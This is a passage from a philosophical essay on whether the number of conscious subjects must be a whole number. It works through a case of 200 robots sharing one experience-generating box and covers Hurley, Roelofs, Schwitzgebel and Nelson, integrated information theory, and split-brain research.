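A different defence of no collapse starts from ordinary minds that nobody has tampered with. Susan Hurley (1994) argues in *Unity and Objectivity* that the contents of consciousness never settle how many minds there are. She builds on Bernard Williams's discussion of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg had objected that Descartes was entitled only to "there is thinking going on". Williams replied that this is too little, because it leaves out whether two thoughts belong together.

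1. Suppose that, at one moment, there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that it is cold. There may or may not be a mind that has both.
2. Something has to settle this. Hurley calls it *i*, which is only a placeholder. If a thought that *p* and a thought that *q* both occur in *i*, the thought that *p* and *q* also occurs in *i*. Without any such index, all thoughts everywhere would belong to one mind.
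3. Contradictions sometimes separate thoughts. Nobody can see a single point of light as wholly red and wholly green, so if both experiences occur, they occur apart. But consistent thoughts can also occur in different minds, and so can exact duplicates.
4. Adding "I" doesn't help. "I am thinking that it is raining" and "I am thinking that it is cold" could be the thoughts of one person or of two.
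5. Adding a name doesn't help either. Two people might each think "I, the one and only Susan Hurley, am thinking", and each be wrong about being the only one.
6. Whatever we add to the thoughts is just more content, and the same question arises about it. So something outside the contents must settle which thoughts belong together.

Hurley argues that we can't replace a general principle with case-by-case checks of whether anyone has both thoughts together, because such checks can't tell one token from duplicates. Lockwood illustrates the same point with his Scrabble tile. After the flip, we have even less to go on, because there is only one combination to find, the bell together with the warmth, the street and the rest, and nothing in it indicates whether it occurs once or 200 times.

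Hurley's view helps the defender of no collapse by weakening the objection that subjects must differ in experience. If Hurley is right, differences in content aren't what make even you and your neighbour separate subjects. Suppose the box produces the thought "I am the only one here". The thought would be the same whether one subject had it and was right or 200 subjects had it and were wrong. So the robots' matching experiences don't prove that there is only one subject.

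Hurley leaves one option for people who want consciousness to depend on nothing outside itself. They can say that there is sometimes no fact about whether two token experiences are identical. She doesn't argue against this, though she thinks it is a lot to accept. A discrete phenomenal realist can't easily accept it, because if there is no fact about how many token experiences there are, there may be none about how many subjects there are.

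But Hurley doesn't say what the outside factor is. She only mentions persons, bodies, places and differences in the brain as possibilities. Lockwood, commenting on her lecture, thinks the unity of consciousness must be based in whatever physically underlies consciousness. After the flip, that appears to be the single box.

Hurley is wary of inferring the structure of consciousness from anatomy. People born without the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres pass almost all the tests of unity that split-brain patients fail. She would prefer a broadly functional criterion, but says that it remains to be specified. Such a criterion seems unlikely to favour 200 subjects, since the box takes in information from all the bodies and does the thinking for all of them. Functional criteria may also give the wrong number of minds. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues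 that if somebody made a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person, standard functionalism would imply that there were three persons, or perhaps only one, when there should be two.

### Two minds in every head, or billions

If 200 subjects can have exactly the same experience without noticing one another, there may be more than one subject in your head too. Thomas Nagel raised this worry in a 1971 article about split-brain patients. In experiments, the two halves of such a patient's brain can act on different information, which suggests two minds. The rest of the time, the patient behaves like anyone else, but two minds could also produce that behavior by cooperating, as two people do when they play a duet. Nagel saw that if anatomy is a reason to count two minds in these patients, it may be a reason to count two in everybody. We would not have noticed, because the two minds would nearly always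 run in parallel. The number would not stop at two, since further cuts could separate vision from speech within a single hemisphere.

How widely Nagel's worry applies depends on what separates the robots. If their bodies separate them, the worry doesn't apply to you, because you have only one body. If a disposition to diverge separates them, there are at least two of you. If subjects can be distinct without anything making them distinct, you can't tell how many there are, and no experience you could have would be evidence about the number.

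Unger argues in *The Mental Problems of the Many* that if people have blurred edges, as clouds do, the number of subjects is far larger. Where there seems to be one brain, there may be many billions that overlap almost completely, each just as able to support a thinking, choosing person. Jonathan Simon calls this the hard problem of the many. He points out that it has awkward consequences for ethics, because larger people would contain more overlapping subjects than smaller ones.

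Cutter describes one argument that your head contains many conscious beings. An exact copy of all of your brain except one neuron, alone in a vat with a computer to stimulate it, could presumably be conscious. If being conscious depends only on what a thing is like in itself, then the same part of your actual brain is conscious too, and so is every other part that leaves out a different neuron. Cutter takes this as a reason to reject physicalism, because he finds it obvious that only one conscious being is in your chair.

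A popular solution for clouds is that the word "cloud" is vague, and each of the many ways to make it precise picks out exactly one of the overlapping objects, so there is exactly one cloud. Segal argues that this solution doesn't work for subjects, because "conscious" doesn't seem to be vague in the same way. Discrete phenomenal realists would find it especially hard to use, since many of them hold their view because they think consciousness has no borderline cases.

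This is a problem for anyone who claims there are exactly 200 subjects after the flip. The box together with A's body is one system, and the box together with B's body is another. If that is enough to make two subjects, then the box without one of its chips should count as a further subject, since it is also a different system and could probably produce nearly all the same experiences. A defender of the claim would have to explain why including a body that contributes nothing to experience makes a new subject, while leaving out a chip does not.

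Roelofs would accept the large numbers. *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024) argues that no metaphysical, phenomenological or moral argument it considers shows that many overlapping minds are worse than many overlapping objects. Theories that multiply minds may be false, but we can't reject them for that reason alone. This view has some merit, at least as far as experience goes. If billions of subjects shared your present experience, it would seem to each of them that there was only one, so its seeming that way to you is weak evidence that there is only one.

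For the robots, this reply solves the problem of 200 subjects having the same experiences, but it also leaves no reason to stop at 200. Schwitzgebel and Nelson report that Roelofs thinks any collection of things makes up a conscious subject, though not necessarily an intelligent one. Roelofs denies that there is an exact moment when two intelligent subjects become one, but subjects in the wider sense can be counted exactly. If everything consists of *n* particles and nothing smaller, there are 2ⁿ − 1 subjects, which is 1,023 for ten particles and vastly more for a robot. Because the switch destroys no particles, the number is the same before and after the flip, and it would stay the same even if somebody turned off the box.

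## Answers that are not whole numbers

A discrete phenomenal realist has to accept something odd whether the 200 subjects collapse into one or all survive the flip. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the problem comes from insisting that the number of subjects in a system be whole. They argue that it can be indeterminate or lie between whole numbers, and their main argument starts with two ordinary brains instead of the robots.

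### Joining two brains

The case comes from Roelofs's 2019 book *Combining Minds*. Two conscious brains start out wholly separate, and somebody joins them one neural connection at a time until they form a single, unified subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson list four possibilities:

1. The number of subjects stays the same, and above zero, throughout.
2. There are no subjects at any stage.
3. The number changes suddenly at some point.
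4. The number changes gradually.

Roelofs can accept a constant number, because on Roelofs's view every collection of things is already a subject. Someone who denies that conscious subjects exist can accept a constant zero. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume both views are wrong, so they have to choose between a sudden change and a gradual one.

They reject the sudden change because it would make the difference between two subjects and one depend on a single tiny connection. They also point out that a believer in sudden changes has to claim that no possible way of joining any two conscious brains passes through even one moment when the number of subjects is unclear or in between. Claiming that some pairs of brains would merge abruptly isn't enough.

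In the doctoral thesis *Combining Minds*, which has the same title as the book, Roelofs (2015) imagines what such a merger might be like for the people involved. Martian scientists put implants into two people's brains, and the links between the implants grow stronger with use. At first, one person might see lights whenever the other thinks hard about mathematics. The two learn to read these signals, much as people read faces, and each may eventually come to perceive the other as an extension of themselves. No stage stands out as the moment when two subjects become one. If both people guard their privacy, they might instead end up as two separate minds in what is effectively one brain, so the outcome depends on more than the amount of wiring.

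*Mind is uncountable*, an essay on an internet forum, argues for the same conclusion with a case of cutting instead of joining, in which a surgeon cuts the fibres between the halves of an awake patient's brain one at a time. The essay assumes that tiny physical changes correspond to tiny mental changes, and that a complete cut leaves two separate experiences. Cutting a single fibre therefore cannot turn one experience into two, so there must be a state in between. The essay defends the first assumption by arguing that otherwise a large mental change could have practically no effect on the physical world, which would leave consciousness with almost no causal role.

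If this premise applies to the number of subjects, it rules out a collapse from 200 subjects to one when the prankster flips the switch. But it may not apply to numbers. A slight fall in the water level can split one lake into two while hardly changing where the water is. Similarly, someone could hold that small physical changes make only small differences to what anyone experiences, and still allow the number of subjects to change abruptly.

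### Water, beams and pennies

Commenters on the essay objected that gradual changes often have abrupt effects. A ball on top of a hill may roll down either side depending on a tiny nudge, and a neuron either fires or does not. Schwitzgebel and Nelson had considered this reply in 2023, calling it the Phase Transition View. Water changes little as it cools, then turns to ice at 0°C. A beam bends a little more with every gram of load until it snaps. Perhaps adding one last connection between two brains could turn two minds into one just as abruptly.

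Ice differs from water in many ways, though, such as being able to support a coin. A comparable transition in Aleph's system would have to instantly change how perception, memory and action worked. Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason to expect such a change for every possible way of connecting the system, or exactly where 201 minds would become one. The essay's author conceded part of the commenters' point, accepting that a moment of experience may last long enough for the brain to turn a tiny cause into a large physical difference. But brain imaging should then be able to detect that difference, so whether there is a jump becomes an empirical question.

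In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) points out that freezing water and snapping beams go through intermediate states if you look closely enough. Someone who rules out in-between cases of consciousness, even ones lasting a millisecond, therefore needs a boundary sharper than any in the brain's ordinary, non-quantum processes. They also face a dilemma. If a jump in consciousness always comes with sudden changes in memory, attention and behaviour, we should observe those changes, and in general we don't. If it comes with no such changes, consciousness makes almost no difference to what we do.

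One way out is to suppose that the jump is very small. Schwitzgebel compares consciousness to money. A person with one penny can buy hardly more than a person with nothing, but the difference between having some money and having none is still sharp. Consciousness might likewise begin with a single speck of experience. Schwitzgebel doubts that this works for animals, since a lizard that has any visual experience presumably sees more than a grey dot. The idea seems to work no better for the joined brains, because both already have rich experience when they supposedly become one.

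Each robot, by contrast, has only one faint shape to itself, so under the bundle rule a tiny amount of experience is enough to make an extra subject. The switch also involves no phase transition, because the box runs exactly as before.

### Unclear numbers and numbers in between

Partway through a gradual change, the number of subjects could be indeterminate or intermediate. It is indeterminate if no fact settles which whole number, say one or two, is right, just as no fact may settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald. It is intermediate if it has a definite value between whole numbers, such as 1.34, just as a glass may be exactly 40% full.

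Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that at least one of these is possible. They report that philosophers they talk to accept indeterminacy more readily than fractions, and they concede that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject instead of some other fraction. But they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractions from someone who takes a naturalistic view of consciousness. In a review of *Combining Minds*, Schwitzgebel (2021) says we could build the concepts needed to make sense of one and a half minds, though we do not have them yet.

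A single number may also be a poor description. If Aleph and its 200 robots are partway between being one subject and 201, calling them 101 subjects makes them sound like a crowd of 101 people. Aleph might also be closely integrated with some robots and only loosely with others, and a total would leave that out. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare such a system to a complicated sky in which the clouds run together. A geometrical description can show precisely how the clouds clump, even if there is no good answer to how many there are.

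### From Tiny Overlap to Massive Overlap

Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe two ways for a system to lie between one subject and several. In the first, its experiences are only partly unified, or it is indeterminate whether they are unified. In the second, every experience and every relation of unity is definite, but unity is not transitive. If the robots share the box experiences, they are an example of the second.

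Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the name Tiny Overlap for the case of the two aliens with a million private experiences each, and Massive Overlap for the case of the green dot and the red dot. Suppose the aliens' brains slowly fuse, turning Tiny Overlap into Massive Overlap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it plausible that, between the two subjects at the start and the one at the end, there is a stage when the number of subjects is neither definitely one nor definitely two.

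The bundle rule gives two subjects at every stage of this process, because each alien always has at least one experience that the other lacks. So if we agree that two subjects have become one, we must be responding to how much the bundles have in common, not counting complete bundles.

Roelofs defends the view that each person contains many smaller subjects. On this view, a merger leads from two subjects to one only if we count subjects that overlap significantly as one. Roelofs counts them this way, much as Lewis does with clouds.

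On this view, there was almost exactly one subject all along, because the 200 robots are close to Massive Overlap. The prankster can therefore flip the switch repeatedly without creating or destroying 199 subjects.

### A formula from ecology

Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not say how to calculate "almost exactly one". Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure diversity, because a wood with 200 barely distinguishable kinds of pine is less diverse than one with 200 very different kinds of tree. In 2012, Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a family of diversity measures that take such similarities into account. Applying one of these measures to minds is only an illustration, and neither they nor Schwitzgebel and Nelson propose it.

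Suppose there are *N* fields of experience, and every pair has the same similarity *s*, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for complete overlap. If all the fields have equal weight, the effective number of fields is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*).

This comes from picking two fields at random, where the same field can come up twice. One time in *N* the two picks are the same field, with similarity 1. Otherwise they are different fields, with similarity *s*. The average similarity is therefore (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*)/*N*, and the effective number is 1 divided by this average. The effective number is *N* if the fields have nothing in common and 1 if they overlap completely.

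We can calculate *s* by dividing the number of token experiences that two fields share by the number that occur in at least one of them. A and B have five experiences between them and share three, so *s* is 3/5. Any two of the 200 robots have 1,000,001 between them and share 999,999, so *s* is 999,999/1,000,001.

| Case, assuming shared tokens | Similarity *s* | Effective number of fields |
|---|---|---|
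| Tiny Overlap | 1/2,000,001 | 1.999999 |
| Two aliens, each sharing half of its million experiences | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Robots A and B before the flip | 3/5 | 1.25 |
| Massive Overlap | 1,000,000/1,000,002 | 1.000001 |
| 200 robots before the flip | 999,999/1,000,001 | 1.000002 |
| 200 robots after the flip | 1 | 1 |

Flipping the switch therefore changes the effective number from about 1.000002 to 1. This shows that a count can behave as Schwitzgebel and Nelson's view suggests it should, but not that this is the right way to count subjects. The effective number varies smoothly with *s*, so a small change in overlap was bound to change it only slightly. Someone who thinks there really are 200 subjects will say the effective number measures how varied their experiences are, not how many subjects have them.

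The exact figures also depend on choices that the facts about the robots don't settle. If we instead define *s* as the fraction of each robot's own experiences that the other shares, *s* is 3/4 for A and B, and the effective number falls from 1.25 to about 1.14. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also suspect that there is no single right way to divide a field into experiences. If so, *s* has no single right value.

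Some results are hard to believe. If ten million robots were connected to the box, their private shapes would outnumber the shared experiences ten to one, but the effective number would still be about 1.000002. The formula also disagrees with some of Schwitzgebel's own verdicts. In *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, he imagines two groups of 1,050,000 linked mental processes that share 100,000 processes, and says there are plausibly exactly two subjects. Treating the processes as experiences gives an effective number of about 1.9.

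The formula also doesn't determine whether the robots share tokens. If each has its own copy of everything, no two fields have any token in common, and the answer is 200 both before and after the flip. Comparing types of experience instead would return the answer to about 1.000002. But then 200 people in separate rooms with almost the same experience would also count as roughly one, and few people would accept that.

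### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom arrives at fractions without considering overlap. His copper-wire computer has one stream of experience before the insulating sheet goes in and two afterward. He imagines an unreliable sheet that lets signals through at random. If it blocks nearly all of them, the halves work almost independently, and if it blocks hardly any, they work as one computer. Bostrom asks whether some cases in between might involve 1.78 experiences, all exactly alike.

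He thinks an ordinary computer with unreliable parts raises the same problem. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99 times in 100, and on one run every gate happens to get it right. Now imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, each with the same luck. At the end of the series, the outputs are pure chance, and the computer only appears to be running the program. If the program produces experience when a reliable computer runs it, then experience is present at the start of the series and absent at the end.

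Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience disappears at some exact degree of unreliability. It can't disappear piece by piece either, because the unreliability affects every part of the program equally. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls while its character stays the same, so that a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. This differs from a pain growing fainter, which changes how the pain feels. He also allows that the number might be indeterminate, in which case talk of fractions would make our concept of a mind more precise.

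These fractions measure how many times an experience occurs, while the formula from ecology measures how much fields differ. Describing the robots could require both. If their box runs on water and has a sheet down the middle, there are two experiences of the bell with the sheet in place and one without it. If the sheet leaks, the number might be between one and two. Sharing and Similarity would then be the two ends of a range, and some robots would neither share one experience of the bell nor each have their own.

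### "But nobody can imagine it"

An obvious objection is that nobody can imagine a subject that is only partly there, or two subjects that are not quite two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine such things is contradictory. In their example, Proust's narrator feels the warmth of his tea and tastes the madeleine, and the two experiences are neither entirely together nor entirely apart. If you try to imagine this, you will probably imagine the warmth and the taste together, which makes them fully unified. Making the taste hazy doesn't help, because you then imagine warmth fully unified with a hazy taste.

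Schwitzgebel gives the same answer about states on the border between being conscious and not. We want to know what such a state is like, but if it were definitely like something, it would definitely be conscious. He compares this to looking for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. He also compares it to a pupil who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can picture 3*i* sheep.

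Schwitzgebel and Nelson add that a different kind of creature might be better at imagining partly unified experiences. An animal whose tentacles were only partly connected to its body could remember or imagine such experiences with an imagination that was itself only partly unified. They suggest it might even have a word for them, such as "dissy".

This reply answers one objection to such subjects but gives no reason to believe they exist. Schwitzgebel also accepts that our failure to imagine them would matter if we had good reason to think that anything of this kind must be imaginable. The reply is hardly necessary for the robots, because we can already imagine them using Lockwood's method of imagining one perspective at a time.

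### Arguments that consciousness has no borderline cases

Some philosophers have tried to explain why a borderline case would have to be conceivable. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Michael Antony lists four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that the concept of a conscious state fails some of them. We understand borderline baldness because we can imagine a row of people with less and less hair. Antony thinks consciousness has no counterpart to hair. Having a point of view cannot serve as one, since anything with a point of view is already conscious. Brain structure cannot either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral about what consciousness depends on.

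In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2017) argues that every borderline case must have a description that could show a competent speaker what makes it borderline. He appeals to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, no physical description could show that a creature was borderline conscious. Descriptions of drifting off to sleep don't show this either, because they are compatible with experience stopping at a sharp moment.

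Goff holds that attending to an experience reveals what it essentially is. If so, there may be no borderline cases of consciousness that we have failed to recognise. Goff would rather accept that consciousness is everywhere than that it is vague.

Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments show, at most, that our concept of consciousness is limited. People in 1500 had concepts of gold and living things that picked out real features of the world, without understanding the borderline cases. He also doubts that introspection reveals as much as Goff's argument requires.

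But even if Antony, Simon and Goff are right, their arguments don't settle the robots' case, because they concern whether there is any experience at all, and every experience in that case is definite. A discrete phenomenal realist also can't get a whole number just by adding up the systems that are definitely conscious, because A and B overlap. Similarly, two peaks can both be definitely above 4,000 metres while it is unclear whether they belong to one mountain or two.

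### Is anything unclear except the word?

We could describe the robots' case completely by listing every token experience and stating, for every pair, whether the two occur together. If the robots share the box experiences, every entry is definite. The list leaves out nothing about what anyone experiences, but people who agree on every entry could still disagree about whether there are 200 subjects or one.

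This suggests that only the word "subject" is unclear. Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. In the first, a case lies partway along a range, as turquoise does between blue and green. The second appears in an example from the philosopher David Papineau, who imagines that a community has a word for whale oil and then starts using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no answer to whether the old word applies to the new product, although nothing about the product is unclear. The community had never needed to decide whether the word stood for a substance or for anything with a certain look and use.

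Like the word for whale oil, "subject" may have a meaning that doesn't settle every case. In an ordinary person, as far as anyone can tell, a complete bundle, a chain of unified experiences and a group of experiences that are nearly all unified are the same thing, so nobody has had to choose between them. The robots have 200 complete bundles but only one chain and, plausibly, one nearly unified group. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* describes how hard it is to see consciousness itself as vague, since even a dim light is definitely a light. The robots' case doesn't require us to see it that way, because all their experiences are definitely conscious.

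Perhaps a good principle could settle how to use the word. Lokhorst (1996), in *Counting the minds of split-brain patients*, looks for such a principle in the logic of belief. In a typical experiment, one half of the patient's brain receives a picture of an apple and the other a picture of a banana. The patient believes that there was an apple and believes that there was a banana, but does not believe that there were both. This fits either two coherent minds, each able to combine its own beliefs, or one incoherent mind that can't combine them. Lokhorst prefers two coherent minds because this hypothesis lets us draw more conclusions from the same evidence. The answer is still two in an imaginary case where it is only half true that the patient believes both things together.

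For robots A and B, this method would presumably give two minds before the flip, since neither combines the circle with the square, and one afterward. But Lokhorst finds that if somebody has three beliefs, no two of which combine, the principle doesn't determine whether they have three coherent minds or one incoherent one. Three robots, each with a private shape, would already fit this pattern, so the method gives no answer for 200 robots.

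If only the word "subject" is unclear, a realist can still claim that all the facts about experience are definite. We could define a subject as a complete bundle, and the number of subjects would then be whole whenever every relation of unity was definite. But that number would depend partly on a decision about language, and discrete phenomenal realists wanted it to be a deep fact about the world. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also point out that counting overlapping fields doesn't resolve cases in which unity itself is indeterminate or comes in degrees.

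The robots become such a case if we give the prankster a dial that gradually weakens the link between A's private circuits and the box. When the dial is at full, the circle and the bell are unified. At zero, A's private circuits might still produce the circle, but it would no longer be unified with the bell. If at some setting no fact settles whether the two are unified, the list of experiences and pairs is incomplete, and no definition of "subject" could complete it.

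Schwitzgebel and Nelson note a difficulty for anyone who believes in such a setting. The following three claims cannot all be true:

- Nothing is vague at the fundamental level of reality.
- Phenomenal unity is fundamental.
- Phenomenal unity can be vague.

Many philosophers have argued that nothing fundamental is vague, and some, including Roelofs, have argued that unity is fundamental. Anyone who accepts both has to deny that unity can be vague. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that Dennett would have denied that unity is fundamental. But the two claims don't rule out definite degrees of unity, so someone who accepts both could still say that, halfway round the dial, the circle and the bell are unified to degree 0.5.

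## What theories of consciousness and human brains can settle

So far we have accepted the story's description of what the robots experience. A scientific theory of consciousness lets us check that description by tying experience to some feature of a system's workings, which we can then look for in the box and the bodies. According to integrated information theory, two robots could never share the experience of a bell in the way described, but according to global workspace theory and higher-order theories, they probably could.

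### One circuit, one subject

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, starts from experience and works back to physics. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list features they think every experience must have. For example, an experience is unified, because you don't see the left side of a room separately from the right. It is also definite, because it includes the scene in front of you but not the wall behind your head. They then look for physical systems whose parts affect one another in a way that has the same features.

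To measure unity, the theory uses a number called φ (phi). We imagine cutting the connections between some of a system's parts and replacing the lost signals with random noise. If the system's present state now does much less to fix its next state, the parts were working together. Let *p* be the probability that the intact system gives to the next state it most strongly points to, and let *q* be the probability of that state after the cut. Then

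φ = *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*).

If the intact system makes the state certain and the cut lowers its probability to ¼, φ is 2. The theory applies a similar calculation to the causes of the present state and takes the lower figure. It uses the cut that makes the least difference for its size, because a system is only as unified as its weakest join. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero.

Most systems contain many overlapping groups of parts with φ above zero. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, the group with the highest φ is conscious and any group that overlaps it is not. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, two units together score 0.17. Adding a third unit lowers the score to 0.13, and one of the original two scores 0.06 alone. So the pair is a conscious system, or complex, and the trio isn't. We then repeat the search among the remaining parts until none are left. *System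 Integrated Information* (2022) applies this procedure to eight units and finds complexes of five, two and one. Because complexes never overlap, there is always a whole number of them.

For A and B both to be conscious as the story describes, the box would have to form one complex with A's private circuits and another with B's. These two groups overlap, so at most one of them can be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set the Impossibility option aside pending an argument like this one. Engineers could build the machine, but A and B would not both have the experiences in the story. Giving each robot its own copy of the bell doesn't help, because the box would still have to belong to two complexes.

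What the machine would experience instead depends on which group has the highest φ. The table gives three possibilities for the 200 robots, assuming that the box could form a complex by itself and that any private circuits left over form small complexes of their own.

| Group with the highest φ | Subjects before the flip | Subjects after the switch disables the private circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The box alone | 201: one with the box's 999,999 experiences and 200 with a single faint shape each | 1 |
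| The box and one robot's circuits | 200: one with a million experiences and 199 with a single faint shape each | 1 |
| The box and all the private circuits | 1, with all 1,000,199 experiences together | 1 |

If the box with one robot's circuits has the highest score, there are 200 subjects, as the story requires, but nearly all of them are tiny. If the robots' circuits are equally well integrated, 200 groups tie for the highest score. The procedure in *System Integrated Information* removes tied groups that overlap, so none of them is conscious and the search continues among the other groups. One slightly better connection in A's body could break the tie, giving A a million experiences, while B's circuits would have only the square.

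Nobody can work out which of these would happen. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that no one has ever computed the theory's measure of consciousness for a real physical system, and that the measure is not even well defined for one.

### Should we accept exclusion?

Tononi and Christof Koch defend the rule against overlap in *Consciousness* (2014). They argue that if one mechanism belonged to two overlapping complexes, we would count the difference it makes more than once. This is a good objection to Similarity, which says that a single process in the box produces 200 bells. It has less force against Sharing, because if there is only one bell, the box makes its difference once, as the conjoined twins' liver does.

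The rule also has a weaker link to experience than the theory's other rules. A's field includes the circle but not the square, and B's includes the square but not the circle, so both fields are definite. We need a further reason to think that two definite experiences can't share a part. Moon (2019) finds it unclear how the claim that experience is definite relates to the rule about physical systems. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, accept that exclusion is not obvious from introspection but call it a reasonable assumption. Early versions of the theory lacked the rule and let complexes overlap, according to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), so an early follower could have accepted the robots.

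Exclusion also allows the number of subjects to jump. Albantakis and colleagues describe six units that form a single complex. After a slight change to the connections, four of the units together score a little higher than all six, so those four form one complex and the other two form another. The number can also drop, as in an example from *The Integrated Information Theory needs Attention* (2024), where two separate complexes no longer count as conscious once they are integrated into a larger one.

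With more units, the jump can be much bigger. Suppose 200 ordinary robots in a network each score 0.150, and the network as a whole scores 0.149. There are then 200 subjects. If an engineer strengthens a few links and the network's score rises by little more than 1%, to 0.151, there is only one subject, because the network now scores higher than any robot. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that tiny structural differences can therefore make arbitrarily large differences to the number of subjects. Schwitzgebel had already complained in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts* (2012) that the rule only exchanges one set of strange results for another. It avoids minds inside minds, but it gives up the principle that beings with similar behaviour, abilities and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

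Defenders of the theory reject that principle. Albantakis and colleagues grant that, seen from outside, their altered six-unit system behaves as a whole almost as much as its four-unit part does. But they think that when several systems share parts, only the one that "exists the most", as measured by φ, exists. They also deny that similar behaviour is a guide to consciousness. They describe three devices that could each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins, passing through matching sequences of internal states. Two form one complex each, but the third splits into two because one of its units sends signals to the others and gets none back.

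This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory much less forceful against Schwitzgebel and Nelson. Their case assumes that consciousness depends on how a system functions. Albantakis and colleagues think an ordinary digital computer could do everything a conscious person does while experiencing nothing, or at least nothing like what we experience. Anyone who agrees with them would already have doubted, before hearing about the box, that the robots were conscious, and anyone who disagrees has little reason to accept exclusion.

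The theory's mathematics is also still at an early stage. Until recently, researchers had computed φ for small model systems, but nobody had proved that any system satisfies exclusion. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) gives the first such proof, for systems with arbitrarily high φ. It also notes that integrated information doesn't vary smoothly with a system's parameters, so the scores themselves may change suddenly, as well as their order.

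### Silent circuits and disabled circuits

Under both Dainton's capacity rule and integrated information theory, it matters whether the switch idles the private circuits or destroys them, though for different reasons. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a system of five units that forms one complex. When they switch one unit from on to off, all five units still belong to the complex, and its total integrated information rises slightly. When they instead fix that unit permanently off, the complex shrinks to the other four units, and the total falls from 10.79 to 3.31.

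According to the theory, this is because a silent unit that could have fired still makes a difference by not firing, while a disabled unit, which could not have fired, makes none. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a working brain region could support experience even if all its neurons were silent. They suggest the experience might be one of empty space.

If the prankster's switch only silences A's private circuits, they may still contribute to experience. The complex they belong to might experience an empty patch where the circle was. But in the case Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe, the private experience is gone, so the switch has to disable the circuits, as in the last column of the table.

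Silencing could still change the number of subjects. φ depends on a system's state as well as its wiring, and Barrett and colleagues expect the conscious parts of a system to shift constantly as its activity changes. If two groups of circuits have almost the same score, turning off a faint circle might change which one scores higher.

### Workspaces and monitors

According to global workspace theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes linked by a shared workspace, and information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and so becomes available to the rest of the mind. In an example from *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, your hearing registers a distant car horn while you are reading. On this theory, you don't experience the horn until you attend to it. Then you can think about it, mention it and remember it.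 In neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of the theory, information enters the workspace completely or not at all.

This can explain the sharp line between hearing the horn and not hearing it, but it doesn't determine how many workspaces there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine seven processes in two clusters, one of three and one of four. Some information reaches all seven, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches only one process in each cluster. They ask whether information would have to reach 85% of the processes to count as globally available, or whether 51.578103% would do. No particular figure seems right, and the theory doesn't rule out overlapping workspaces.

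The robots fit this picture if each has its own systems for speech, memory and planning. The bell is available to both sets of systems, the circle only to A's, and the square only to B's. But the theory makes it harder to keep the circle private to A. The circle becomes conscious only if it is widely available, and most of the robots' thinking happens in the box. If the box's planning system can use the circle, it seems that B can too. To prevent this, the engineers would have to put more of A's thinking in A's body, or have the box plan for each robot separately, and the more they did this, the less the robots would share.

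Flipping the switch changes what is in the workspace but not which systems have access to it. If A and B are two subjects because each has its own systems for using what the box provides, they are still two after the flip. If they are one because nearly everything is available to both, they were already one before it. Global workspace theory therefore gives no reason to expect a collapse unless we add the bundle rule.

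According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when another state of the right kind represents it. You consciously hear a bell because part of your mind represents you as hearing one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that several higher-order systems could represent the same state. If A and B each have a system that monitors the box, both systems can pick out the same bell.

Whether this is Sharing or Similarity depends on the version of the theory. If the experience is the state in the box, there is one bell experience, and both robots are aware of it. If the higher-order states make up the experience, there are two, because A's monitor and B's monitor are in different states, even though the box runs only once. This second version gives Similarity a physical basis, which it otherwise lacks. The monitors would still produce two experiences after the flip, so there would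 still be two subjects. If the only monitor is in the box, there is one bell experience on either version.

Some higher-order theorists think the monitor's state has content like "I myself am hearing a bell", which seems to require a definite "I". Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that in a partly unified system, this content might be indeterminate between "I" and "we", or false.

### Two digits and a divided brain

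Nobody has built the robots, but surgeons have separated the halves of many patients' brains to treat epilepsy. When experimenters show each half a different picture, the results mostly suggest two separate streams of information. In 1990, the neuropsychologist Justine Sergent published results that more closely resembled the robot case.

Hurley describes three of Sergent's experiments. In each, Sergent showed three patients a pair of digits, one to each half of the brain, and the patients answered by pushing a lever with either hand.

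- Asked whether the digits were the same or different, the patients did no better than chance.
- Asked which digit was higher, they found the task very easy and were highly accurate.
- Asked whether one digit was higher or the two were equal, they did considerably better than chance. An hour later, they again failed to say whether digits were the same or different.

This is strange, because if 7 is higher than 6, they can't be the same digit. Sergent suggested that the halves of the brain share information about quantity but not about which digit is which. Hurley considers a hypothetical patient for whom all this information is conscious. The sight of the 7 might be unified with the awareness that it is higher, but not with the sight of the 6. The awareness that the 7 is higher might also be unified with the awareness that the other digit is lower. This would be partial unity, like Sharing.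 Hurley also allows that there might be two streams with some duplicate contents, or that some of the information might be unconscious.

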